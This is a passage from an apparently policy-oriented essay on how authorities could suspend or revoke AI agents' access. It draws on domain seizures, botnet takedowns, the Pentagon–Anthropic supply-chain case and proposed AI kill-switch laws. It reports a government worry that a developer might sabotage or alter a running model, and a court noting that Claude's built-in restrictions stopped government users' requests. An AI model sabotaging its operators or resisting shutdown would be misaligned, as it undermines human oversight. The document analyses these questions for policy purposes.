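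ICANN's *The Value of Assessing Collateral Damage Before Requesting a Domain Seizure*, written before the No-IP case, gave investigators questions to ask about harm to legitimate sites. Revoking a certificate that many agents share could repeat the No-IP mistake by disabling legitimate agents along with the harmful one. Before anyone revokes a credential, its issuer should therefore have to state how many agents depend on it, and should ask the operator to stop the harmful agent unless the operator is a suspect. Microsoft's experience also suggests testing any filter on real traffic before relying on it.

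### ICANN's short list of abuses

Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars, and registries for general endings, to act against five technical abuses: malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of the other four. A registrar with actionable evidence that a customer is using a domain name for one of these must take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. Copyright infringement isn't on the list, so these rules wouldn't have required anyone to act against Dajaz1.

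Anyone who finds such abuse should first report it to the company best placed to deal with it, such as the registrar, the registry or the site's host. CADE's *Submitting DNS abuse complaints to ICANN* describes ICANN's guide on how to do this and when to complain to ICANN itself.

In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations under the new rules. They led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domain names and the disabling of more than 350 phishing sites. In July 2024, ICANN sent a breach notice to the registry for .top, which it said had failed to deal properly with phishing reports. The registry risked losing its contract if it didn't improve. ICANN was willing to use the rules, but these figures don't measure how many suspensions were mistaken.

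The list limits what ICANN can demand, but registrars may still suspend names for other reasons in their customer contracts, and courts can demand more than ICANN can. In December 2025, the Delhi High Court considerably widened the duties of registrars and registries in a trademark case, a change Dawson (2026) complained about to ICANN on behalf of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group. If issuers of agent credentials adopted a similar list, they would need to specify both when members must act and when they must not. Otherwise a member could suspend a competitor's agent under its own terms and expect the others to do the same.

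### The wrong reason: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A list of permitted grounds offers little protection when an authority's real reason differs from its stated one. In 2026, American courts had to decide whether this had happened to Anthropic.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" by February 27, and Anthropic refused. That afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

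Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the department's systems. The government then dropped this argument and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

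On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it. Michael wrote the memorandum meant to justify the government's announcements only after they were made. The day after the formal designation, he told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a saboteur. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

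Lin had suspended the measures on March 26, after 27 days. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to another model for a government contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

However, the department had also excluded Claude under a second law, which only the federal appeals court in Washington can review. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion, partly because the country was fighting a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's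 views on AI regulation. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law Lin applied covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The appeals court held that the second definition doesn't require the supplier to have a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the definition was meant for deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The difference in wording explains why both rulings can stand, but the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives from largely the same events.

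On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. The technology trade group CCIA has also criticized the September decision for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

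The dispute differs from revoking an agent because the government was a customer, and even Lin agreed that it could choose another supplier. An authority that revokes an agent's permissions also binds customers who still want to use it, so it should have to meet a higher standard. The department also gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, which may be reasonable for software embedded in many systems, but an agent that is stealing would have to be stopped much sooner.

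The September decision still suggests that judges might read the AI Kill Switch Act's requirement of a proportionate order loosely. The second law allows an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", but the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each use of Claude. This risk strengthens the case for making the Secretary justify any broad order in writing.

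Anthropic also had unusually good evidence of motive, because the president and Hegseth had attacked it on social media. A more discreet official could use the same powers without revealing a motive publicly, and the travel company could hardly afford two lawsuits to look for evidence of one.

### The wrong reason: WhatsApp and rival chatbots

Private companies can abuse this kind of power too. Anthropic has cut off competitors, and Meta did so on a much larger scale. From January 15, 2026, Meta's terms barred companies such as OpenAI from offering general-purpose chatbots on WhatsApp, leaving Meta's assistant as the only one available. Meta later offered to readmit rivals for a fee.

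In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy. On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI chatbots while an antitrust investigation continued. Meta had five working days to comply (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order could last until June 2029, and Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Meta said it would appeal, calling the order "regulatory overreach" that made European businesses subsidize some of the world's largest companies.

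The Commission published its full decision in October. It rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, and found a risk of irreparable harm to the market for AI assistants. It could base this finding on the effects of Meta's policy without proving what Meta's executives had intended. That makes competition law a more practical check on improper motives than a retaliation claim, but mainly against companies with considerable market power. It would be unlikely to reach a small hotel that refused OpenAI's agent.

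Meta had excluded a whole category of products, not a specific agent that had harmed someone. If a chatbot on WhatsApp began stealing users' passwords, Meta should be able to suspend it immediately, even while an order protects the access of Meta's competitors. To prevent Meta from abusing this exception, it should have to show the regulator its evidence within days and apply the same standard to its own assistant.

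### The damage one bad decision can do

A bad decision does more damage the more people it cuts off and the longer it takes to correct. The table applies this to the travel company, using the most similar case for each kind of decision.

| Who makes the mistake | What the travel company loses | Nearest case | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority, through a list every site checks | Its agent's access everywhere | mooo.com, 84,000 sites | A day and a half, with effects for about three more days |
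| Developer | One developer's models | Belo, more than 60 accounts | 15 hours |
| Issuer in a federation | Access to every member site | None yet | Unknown |
| One very large platform | Customers on that platform | WhatsApp | Nearly five months until the EU's order |

An ordinary website can do the least damage, since the travel company's customers can book elsewhere. A central authority can do the most, but the harm depends on what it orders. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a mistaken order to suspend the travel company's account would do about as much harm as a developer's mistake, but an order to stop a popular model could affect more people than the No-IP seizure did.

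A federation needs more safeguards for expelling an issuer than for suspending an agent. Wrongly suspending an agent harms one operator, but wrongly expelling an issuer would harm many, much as the mooo.com seizure took down every site under that name.

The smallest of the three mistaken domain seizures lasted the longest. The mooo.com seizure took down 84,000 sites for about a day and a half, while Dajaz1, a single music blog, was down for fewer than 400 days, about 250 times as long. Thousands of people complained at once about mooo.com, and Microsoft had to deal with millions of angry users, but the government could ignore one blog's owner for a year. A small operator whose agent is wrongly suspended is likely to be in the same position as that owner.

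Corrections also have to reach every site, and a notice that restores an agent's access can get lost as easily as one that revokes it. A suspension should therefore include an end date that each site can read for itself. Unless the authority renewed the suspension with fresh evidence, the agent would regain access on that date, even if the authority forgot about it or the correction never arrived. A dangerous agent might return because someone missed a deadline, so the authority should replace the suspension with a full revocation once the evidence is confirmed.

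## Enforcement across borders: evidence from botnet takedowns

American officials could seize mooo.com through a company in their own country. A botnet is harder to reach, because its servers may be in several countries and its infected machines in more than a hundred. Police, courts and security companies have been disrupting botnets for almost two decades, so there is good evidence of what happens when people try to stop the same software in many places at once.

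### How investigators disable a botnet

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malware and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each infected machine regularly contacts a control server for instructions, such as to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic.

Police can seize a botnet's control server, but they need the cooperation of the country where it is located, and the criminals may have backup servers. If the malware finds its server through a domain name, a registry can point the name to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run. The sinkhole records which machines contact it and gives them no harmful instructions. Both methods leave the malware on the infected machines.

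Whoever controls the server may also be able to send commands. A stop command halts the malware until something restarts it, and a removal command deletes it. Either command changes software on a stranger's computer, and doing that without legal authority is a crime in many countries.

### Conficker: a blockade by volunteers

Conficker began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them. Each day it generated 250 domain names from the date and tried to reach its controllers through them. The controllers needed only one of these names, so defenders had to block them all. Researchers worked out how Conficker generated the names and could calculate them in advance.

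In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, that included ICANN, domain registries, security companies and academics. The registries blocked names under their own rules, without a court order. They had to be careful because some names already had owners. The list for March 13, for example, included wnsux.com, which belonged to Southwest Airlines.

In early March, researchers found a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, under about 110 endings, most of them belonging to countries. The group had less than four weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and it largely succeeded. Each infected machine would try only 500 of the day's names, so if the defenders missed one name, about 1% of the machines would contact it that day. If the criminals obtained one name every day, half the machines would connect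 to them within about ten weeks.

The criminals got around the blockade because the new version could pass updates directly between infected machines. In April they used this to install spam software and fake antivirus programs. The defenders couldn't send a removal command, because Conficker accepted only updates digitally signed by its authors. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, long after the criminals had abandoned them.

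### Coreflood: a court order for one country

The Coreflood botnet stole passwords and bank details and infected more than two million computers over almost ten years. In April 2011, the US Justice Department sued 13 unidentified people in a federal court in Connecticut. The court let the government seize five control servers and 29 domain names, and run a replacement server that sent a stop command to infected computers in the United States. Estonian authorities seized several older servers, but computers outside the United States received no stop command.

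The command ended the running program, but Coreflood started again whenever the owner restarted the computer. It then contacted the government's server and received another stop command. Within about ten days, requests from American computers fell from almost 800,000 a day to fewer than 100,000. The pause also kept Coreflood's authors from updating it, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up.

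The FBI asked for written consent to remove Coreflood permanently. About two dozen organisations agreed, and the FBI deleted it from roughly 19,000 of their computers. The operation ended in June, about two months after it began. Abroad, the malware had lost its control servers but stayed on any computer whose owner hadn't removed it.

### Emotet: one removal file for every country

The operators of the Emotet botnet sold other criminals access to the computers they had infected. In January 2021, after an investigation of about two years, authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over Emotet's servers. Each country acted under its own law on the servers in its territory, and the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated the operation.

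Germany's federal police prepared a file that the seized servers delivered as if it were an ordinary Emotet update. The file made infected computers contact only servers under police control, and on April 25 it deleted Emotet. The three-month delay gave administrators time to look for other malware that Emotet had let in, which the file didn't remove.

This was much more thorough than the Coreflood operation, but it set an uncomfortable precedent. Few owners would object to losing Emotet, yet the file ran on computers in countries that had taken no part in the operation, so a police force had changed software far outside its jurisdiction. Emotet returned in November 2021, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it.

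### PlugX: each country decides for itself

The people who organized the PlugX removals avoided that problem by asking each government first. PlugX is spying malware, and one variant spreads through USB drives. According to the Justice Department, the hackers behind it worked for the Chinese government. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for an abandoned IP address that this variant still contacted. Over the next six months, machines at almost 2.5 million IP addresses in 170 countries connected to it.

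PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which Sekoia could have sent to every infected machine. Sekoia instead let governments decide whether to authorise removal on their own territory. France began removing PlugX in July 2024. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. Eleven days later, the Justice Department announced that the operation had removed PlugX from 4,258 American computers. The FBI had tested the command before using it, and it notified owners of the removal through their internet providers.

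Sekoia reported that 34 countries asked for data about their PlugX infections, but only about ten went ahead with its removals. The malware therefore survived in most of the countries where Sekoia had found it. It also survived on USB drives and offline computers. Asking each government was still the right choice for a private company with no legal authority of its own. But for an urgent threat, countries would need to settle the legal questions beforehand.

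### A network with paying customers

An operation in January 2026 is closer to the problem of AI agents, because its target was a business. IPIDEA, a Chinese company, sold customers the use of other people's internet connections, which made the customers' traffic seem to come from an ordinary home. Some device owners had knowingly installed the software to earn money from spare bandwidth, but others did not know that an app or a cheap TV box contained it. Google said that in one week of January it saw more than 550 groups of hackers and other malicious users using IPIDEA's addresses.

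Google took legal action in the United States to take down domains that controlled devices in the IPIDEA network, and shared its findings with other companies. It also used the security software on certified Android devices to warn users and remove apps containing IPIDEA software. When Google announced the operation on January 28, it estimated that the network had lost millions of devices. Google didn't need approval from any other government because it could act through American courts and its own software. However, devices without Google's protection kept the IPIDEA software, and the network's operators remained free to rebuild it.

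Google had strong evidence of abuse, but not all of IPIDEA's customers were criminals, and device owners who had agreed to share their connections lost some income. One company had in effect made a decision for users in many countries. The decision was probably right, but those users had no obvious way to contest it.

### What carries over to AI agents

An agent that uses a developer's servers has the same weakness as a botnet with one control server, while an agent built on an open-weight model is more like later versions of Conficker, which didn't depend on any single server. Stopping a botnet or an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Emotet's removal file didn't remove the malware Emotet had installed for other criminals, and revoking an agent won't close the accounts it has opened or delete code it has planted.

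Stop commands are harder to apply to AI agents than to botnets. Coreflood and PlugX accepted commands from whoever controlled the server, so investigators could use the criminals' own mechanism to stop them. A well-designed agent should accept a stop command only from someone with the right key, as Conficker did, because otherwise any competitor could halt it. A government would then need its own key or the help of someone who has one. If every government had a key, attackers could get in through the least secure one, so it is better for operators to keep the keys and for courts to order them to act.

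The biggest difference from a botnet is that an agent may have a lawful owner and useful work to do. The travel agent, for example, may be halfway through 300 legitimate bookings when someone reports a stolen card. Police kept the Emotet operation secret so that the criminals couldn't move their servers, but an honest operator should get a phone call. Botnet methods are best suited to agents whose operator is a criminal, has lost control or can't be found.

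### Ukraine's request to ICANN

Governments cooperate against botnets because hardly anyone defends botnets, but they agree much less often when the target belongs to another state. On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, including .ru, and to help revoke the security certificates of sites that used them. It also asked ICANN to shut down the root servers in Russia, which computers consult to find the registry for each ending. Ukraine argued that these measures would hinder Russian propaganda and cyberattacks.

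ICANN refused two days later. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its policies didn't let it disconnect a country's top-level domain on its own. ICANN also could not revoke the certificates, and independent organisations ran the root servers. Revoking .ru would have affected about five million domain names, including those of Russians who opposed the war.

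ICANN was right to refuse Ukraine's request, even though Ukraine had an exceptionally strong moral case. If ICANN had agreed, other governments would have made their own requests, and countries that feared disconnection would have had good reason to build separate systems. A worldwide body that listed issuers of agents' credentials would face the same pressure. It shouldn't be able to expel every issuer in a country because of what that country's government has done.

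### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Private companies don't always show the same restraint. On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49%. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and Nayara's employees lost their email and Teams accounts.

Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft was acting on its own interpretation of the EU's sanctions and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, before the court ruled. Microsoft had said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

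For eight days, European sanctions disrupted an Indian company's work in India through its American supplier, Microsoft. Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe, so its caution was understandable. The same could happen to an operator of AI agents, and the disruption could be worse if the agents handled payments or deliveries. A developer that suspends a foreign customer because of another country's law should identify the provision that requires the suspension. It should also give notice where the law allows, since sanctions on an owner are not evidence that an agent is doing harm.

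### Britain's proposed emergency power

In June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill before the House of Commons, with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. The amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one.

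The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant network or information system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. An AI travel agent using stolen cards would fall far short of this threshold.

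Sobel's text is unusually detailed about how a shutdown order would be carried out. Data centres would need to have the necessary equipment, maintain a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If the government stepped in because an operator seemed to be breaking these rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

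However, the duties fall on the data centre's operator, which may only rent space and power to a cloud company. Such an operator can't see which program on a customer's machines is dangerous. To stop a single AI system, the minister would need the cloud company's help. Without it, the only choice might be to switch off many innocent customers too.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, including the power to shut down data centres. He called them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system that threatened critical infrastructure, Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Howse (2026) reported on September 4 in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

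A week later, the government rejected the kill switch. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Its main reason was that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't prevent anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report, adds that the proposal could still go through Parliament but was unlikely to become law without the government's support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought a switch would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

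This objection works well against anyone who expects a British switch to control AI development, but it is weaker against Sobel, whose amendment also covers an emergency in which the harmful system is running in a data centre within the government's reach. Stopping that system could protect a hospital even if someone restarted it abroad the next day. Police regularly seize botnet servers because interruptions are useful, even though the same objection would apply.

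The government then took a different approach with an amendment of October 19, which, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. For example, if a British energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier.

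Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and that regulation already delays some of them. She cites research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. This dependence also limits the threat behind the new powers, because a developer might leave the British market rather than obey. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

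MPs are still considering a power to stop AI systems. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It also acknowledged that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. The committee is now collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, which Britain could promote during its G20 presidency in 2027.

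In the meantime, the National Cyber Security Centre advises British organisations to keep a way to "pull the plug" quickly if one of their own agents behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

### A developer, a host and an operator in three countries

Suppose the travel company is in Brazil, rents computers in Germany and uses an American developer's model. Its agent starts buying tickets from a British airline with stolen cards. Each country could issue an order against the company in its territory, if its law allowed it.

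| Country making the order | Who must obey | What the order can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer | The agent's use of that developer's model, wherever the agent runs | The agent, on another model |
| Germany | Host | The program on the German machines | A copy on another host |
| Brazil | Operator | Every agent the travel company controls | Agents it hides or has lost control of |
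| Britain | Airline and British payment companies | Purchases through those companies | Purchases elsewhere |

A national order can therefore reach the agent, but usually only through something the agent depends on. The American order would probably work fastest, and the Brazilian one could be the most complete if the travel company is honest. Britain, where the victim is, has the weakest position of the four.

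British officials could ask the other governments for help, but formal legal assistance is slow. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, has a faster channel. Its members keep 24-hour contact points and can ask one another to preserve computer data. Preserving the agent's logs would help investigators, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying tickets.

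Governments could use the same contact points for requests to suspend an agent. The country receiving a request would decide under its own law, as countries did with PlugX, but would have to answer within hours. It could suspend the agent for a day or two on limited evidence and ask for more evidence before extending the suspension. Governments could agree on this much more easily than on a worldwide authority, and no country would have to carry out an order that its own courts would reject.

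Sharing the evidence may be difficult too. Telecompaper reports that Britain's bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If so, British officials could send the airline's evidence to Germany and the United States but not to Brazil, where the operator is. An exception for urgent reports about an active agent would be sensible if officials removed personal data the recipient didn't need.

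Orders from different countries can also conflict. If an American official ordered the developer to cut off the travel company and a Brazilian court ordered it to restore service, the developer would probably obey the American order, since its staff and servers are in the United States. Brazilian customers would then depend on a decision that their own courts couldn't change. To reduce this risk, an order that affects a foreign operator should cover only the account involved, and the government issuing it should notify the operator's government at once.

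Often the airline wouldn't need a government's help, because the developer or the host could suspend the travel company under its terms of service. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines in a country that won't cooperate, no foreign order will stop the agent at its source, but other governments can still require companies in their territory to refuse the agent's purchases.

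## What hearing is owed, and when

The travel company may be innocent. A customer might have disputed a genuine charge, or an airline might have confused the company's agent with another one from the same host. The company can clear this up only if someone tells it what its agent is accused of doing and listens to the answer. Lawyers call the rules for this due process. The main dispute about emergencies is whether the hearing must come before the revocation or can follow it.

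### What due process asks for

Due process normally requires notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial decision-maker. For the travel company, notice means a message telling it that its agent has lost access. According to FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment*, a notice doesn't have to explain the whole legal procedure, as long as people can understand what the government plans to do. The reasons should be specific enough to check. Belo heard only that it had broken Anthropic's usage policy, so it had nothing to look up. A list of five ticket purchases, with times, would let the travel company search its records in minutes.

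A licensing board can hold the hearing instead of a court, and an exchange of documents would probably settle most disputes about card payments. An official who enforces the rules may also make the first decision. EBSCO's *Procedural due process* explains that the US Supreme Court has accepted this where a neutral adjudicator can then rehear every question of fact and law.

American courts often let the hearing come later. Agencies don't have to hold one at the outset if they hold it before the final order takes effect, according to Justia's *Procedural Due Process*. The Supreme Court even accepted wartime rent controls set without a hearing, because landlords could go to court afterwards. But a state should let a driver dispute liability for an accident before it suspends their licence for failing to put up money for the damages. Chanrobles' *The Procedure Which Is Due Process* notes that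 a licence may be essential to someone's livelihood.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a horse-racing case, is closer to the suspension of an agent. New York had suspended a trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before any hearing, but it still ruled for him because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided his appeal.

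### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

The usual American test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court decision of 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how much extra safeguards would probably help;
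- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, explains that people in his position could see and answer the evidence at a later hearing, and would receive all their missed benefits if they won. Justice William Brennan dissented, pointing out that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure. Back payments don't reverse a foreclosure, and an operator has a similar problem, since nobody can give the travel company back the customers who booked elsewhere during a mistaken suspension.

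The first factor favours the travel company, because its business may depend on the agent. The second depends on the evidence. A bank's report of a stolen card is usually reliable, but a pattern flagged by software may have an innocent explanation that only the operator knows. The third favours acting before a hearing, because an agent can do a lot of damage in even an hour. A court would probably accept a short suspension with a prompt hearing afterwards. A permanent revocation is harder to justify without a hearing, because the suspension has already stopped the harm and left time to hold one.

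### Why these rules rarely bind companies

The due process clauses of the US Constitution restrict governments, which is why the Court referred to "official action". If a developer closes the travel company's account, or United turns away the company's agent, the company has to rely on any contract it has and on ordinary laws such as competition law.

The constitutional rules can still apply when a government orders a company to cut someone off, or pressures it so heavily that the decision is really the government's. An account suspension under the AI Kill Switch Act would count as official action even though the developer carried it out. The rules probably don't apply when a developer acts after a friendly warning from an official, and the travel company might never learn about the warning.

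### A court order against a revocation: DigiCert in 2024

A private revocation can still end up in court. In July 2024, the certificate issuer DigiCert found a mistake in one of its methods for checking that customers controlled their domain names. The company had left out an underscore at the start of a random code that customers placed in their domain records. The mistake affected 83,267 web certificates. Industry rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them all, even if no one had misused them.

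DigiCert alerted its customers on the evening of July 29, about 20 hours after filing its first report on the problem, according to Mozilla's incident thread. Some mistook the email for phishing, and others said they never received it. One customer, the health-industry company Alegeus Technologies, said it couldn't replace its certificates in time. It asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, which stops someone from acting until the court can consider the case properly. The court granted the order on July 30, less than four hours before the deadline.

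The CA/B Forum, which writes the industry's rules, later discussed the arguments in *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025). Alegeus relied on its contract and made no constitutional claim. It argued that DigiCert had broken a promise to provide valid certificates, that millions of people would suffer if Alegeus lost its certificates, and that a seven-day delay was minor. In its slides, the Forum replied that the court hadn't seen all the contract documents and that the industry's rules require customers to accept that an issuer may revoke immediately when the rules demand it. It added that someone needs to explain how the public benefits from web certificates and why they need security controls.

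The order protected only Alegeus, but within an hour DigiCert extended the limit for replacing certificates from 24 hours to as many as 120. It had already been discussing the risk to critical infrastructure with browser makers and other customers. DigiCert (2024) told customers to email their account number, their exceptional circumstances and the date they would finish. So many applied that on August 1 the staff stopped judging the reasons and let everyone wait until August 3, except customers who had already replaced their certificates. DigiCert had resolved its dispute with Alegeus by the time it revoked the remaining certificates on August 3.

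The delay kept improperly checked certificates in use for four more days. It also showed other customers that a lawsuit could delay revocation, and one critic quoted in the slides feared that customers would use such court orders "en masse" to evade security controls. But the delay also let Alegeus's users keep access to their healthcare accounts and let other customers avoid cutting off critical services. Chrome's team agreed that the difficulties were real. On the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2024), one contributor saw little point in punishing customers for the issuer's error.

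The court-ordered delay was probably right, because DigiCert's incident report describes no misuse of a certificate and an outage would have affected many people. The same order would have been dangerous if a thief had held Alegeus's private key. Issuers of agents' credentials should therefore set different deadlines for an issuer's paperwork error and a stolen key, whereas the web's rules gave DigiCert 24 hours for both.

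Nobody in the industry could grant Alegeus an exception. When DigiCert asked Chrome's team for its view, the team replied that no single organisation owned the rules and that it had no authority to waive them. DigiCert had to decide alone, and it had reason to be strict. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that Chrome had announced only a month earlier that it would drop Entrust, partly for late revocations. A federation of agent issuers should decide in advance who can grant a short delay, and publish the grounds for granting one.

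Some people in the industry would rather discourage the lawsuits. One suggestion in the Forum's slides is to publish the names of offenders and ask courts for sanctions. A participant in Mozilla's thread wanted issuers to ban customers who sue, and another thought DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling anyone. Revoking first would have prevented the lawsuit but given Alegeus no warning. DigiCert replied that it didn't think it could restrict people's right to use the courts. It also opposed letting issuers revoke without a reason, because some had used revocation as leverage to keep customers.

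A member of Chrome's team more usefully suggested checking each customer by several independent methods, so that a flaw in one wouldn't require a revocation. An issuer could, for example, confirm both the travel company's domain name and its company registration.

### Appeals under the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown order would stay in force while the company challenged it. The House text gives the company 48 hours to petition the Secretary of Homeland Security for reconsideration. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the petition is denied. A company that files at the last minute could be shut down for a week and never get an answer. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

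Counting silence as refusal prevents the Secretary from keeping the company waiting indefinitely, but it leaves the company without reasons for the refusal. The bill doesn't require the original order to give reasons either. The Secretary has to report the finding behind the order to Congress, so sending the company a one-page version would take little extra work and would give the judges something to review.

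The first appeal goes to the same official who issued the order. This can be fair if a neutral court then reviews the whole case afresh, as in the cases EBSCO describes. But the bill doesn't specify how closely the D.C. Circuit should review the order, and appeals courts usually work from an agency's own record and hear no witnesses.

Under the bill, a company would get a hearing before a fine but not before a shutdown, which could cost it far more. That makes sense during an emergency, because a fine can wait, but less sense afterwards, since the bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order and doesn't require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

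Only the company that receives the order can use either appeal. Operators and users only receive notice. If the Secretary ordered a developer to suspend the travel company's account, the developer would lose one customer's fees, which is hardly enough to justify challenging the government. The travel company would have much more to lose but no appeal under the Act. It could try suing under general administrative law, but the government would probably argue that Congress meant the Act's procedure to be the only one.

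Whether the Constitution would require a hearing depends on what the order stops. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government had decided to stop paying for care at a nursing home. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the decision affected them only indirectly. Customers of a model that the Secretary shut down completely would be in much the same position, but an operator whose own account the Secretary had singled out would have a stronger claim.

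Congress could avoid that argument by giving the operator of a suspended account the same 48-hour petition. It should also let the operator see the evidence. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws would not cover nonpublic information that a developer submits, which could include the logs that would clear the travel company.

### Asking a court first

Anthropic's draft bill would put the hearing before the shutdown. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department or official could suspend one, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The first suspension would last 45 days, Rijo reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department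 or outside evaluators, Hashim writes.

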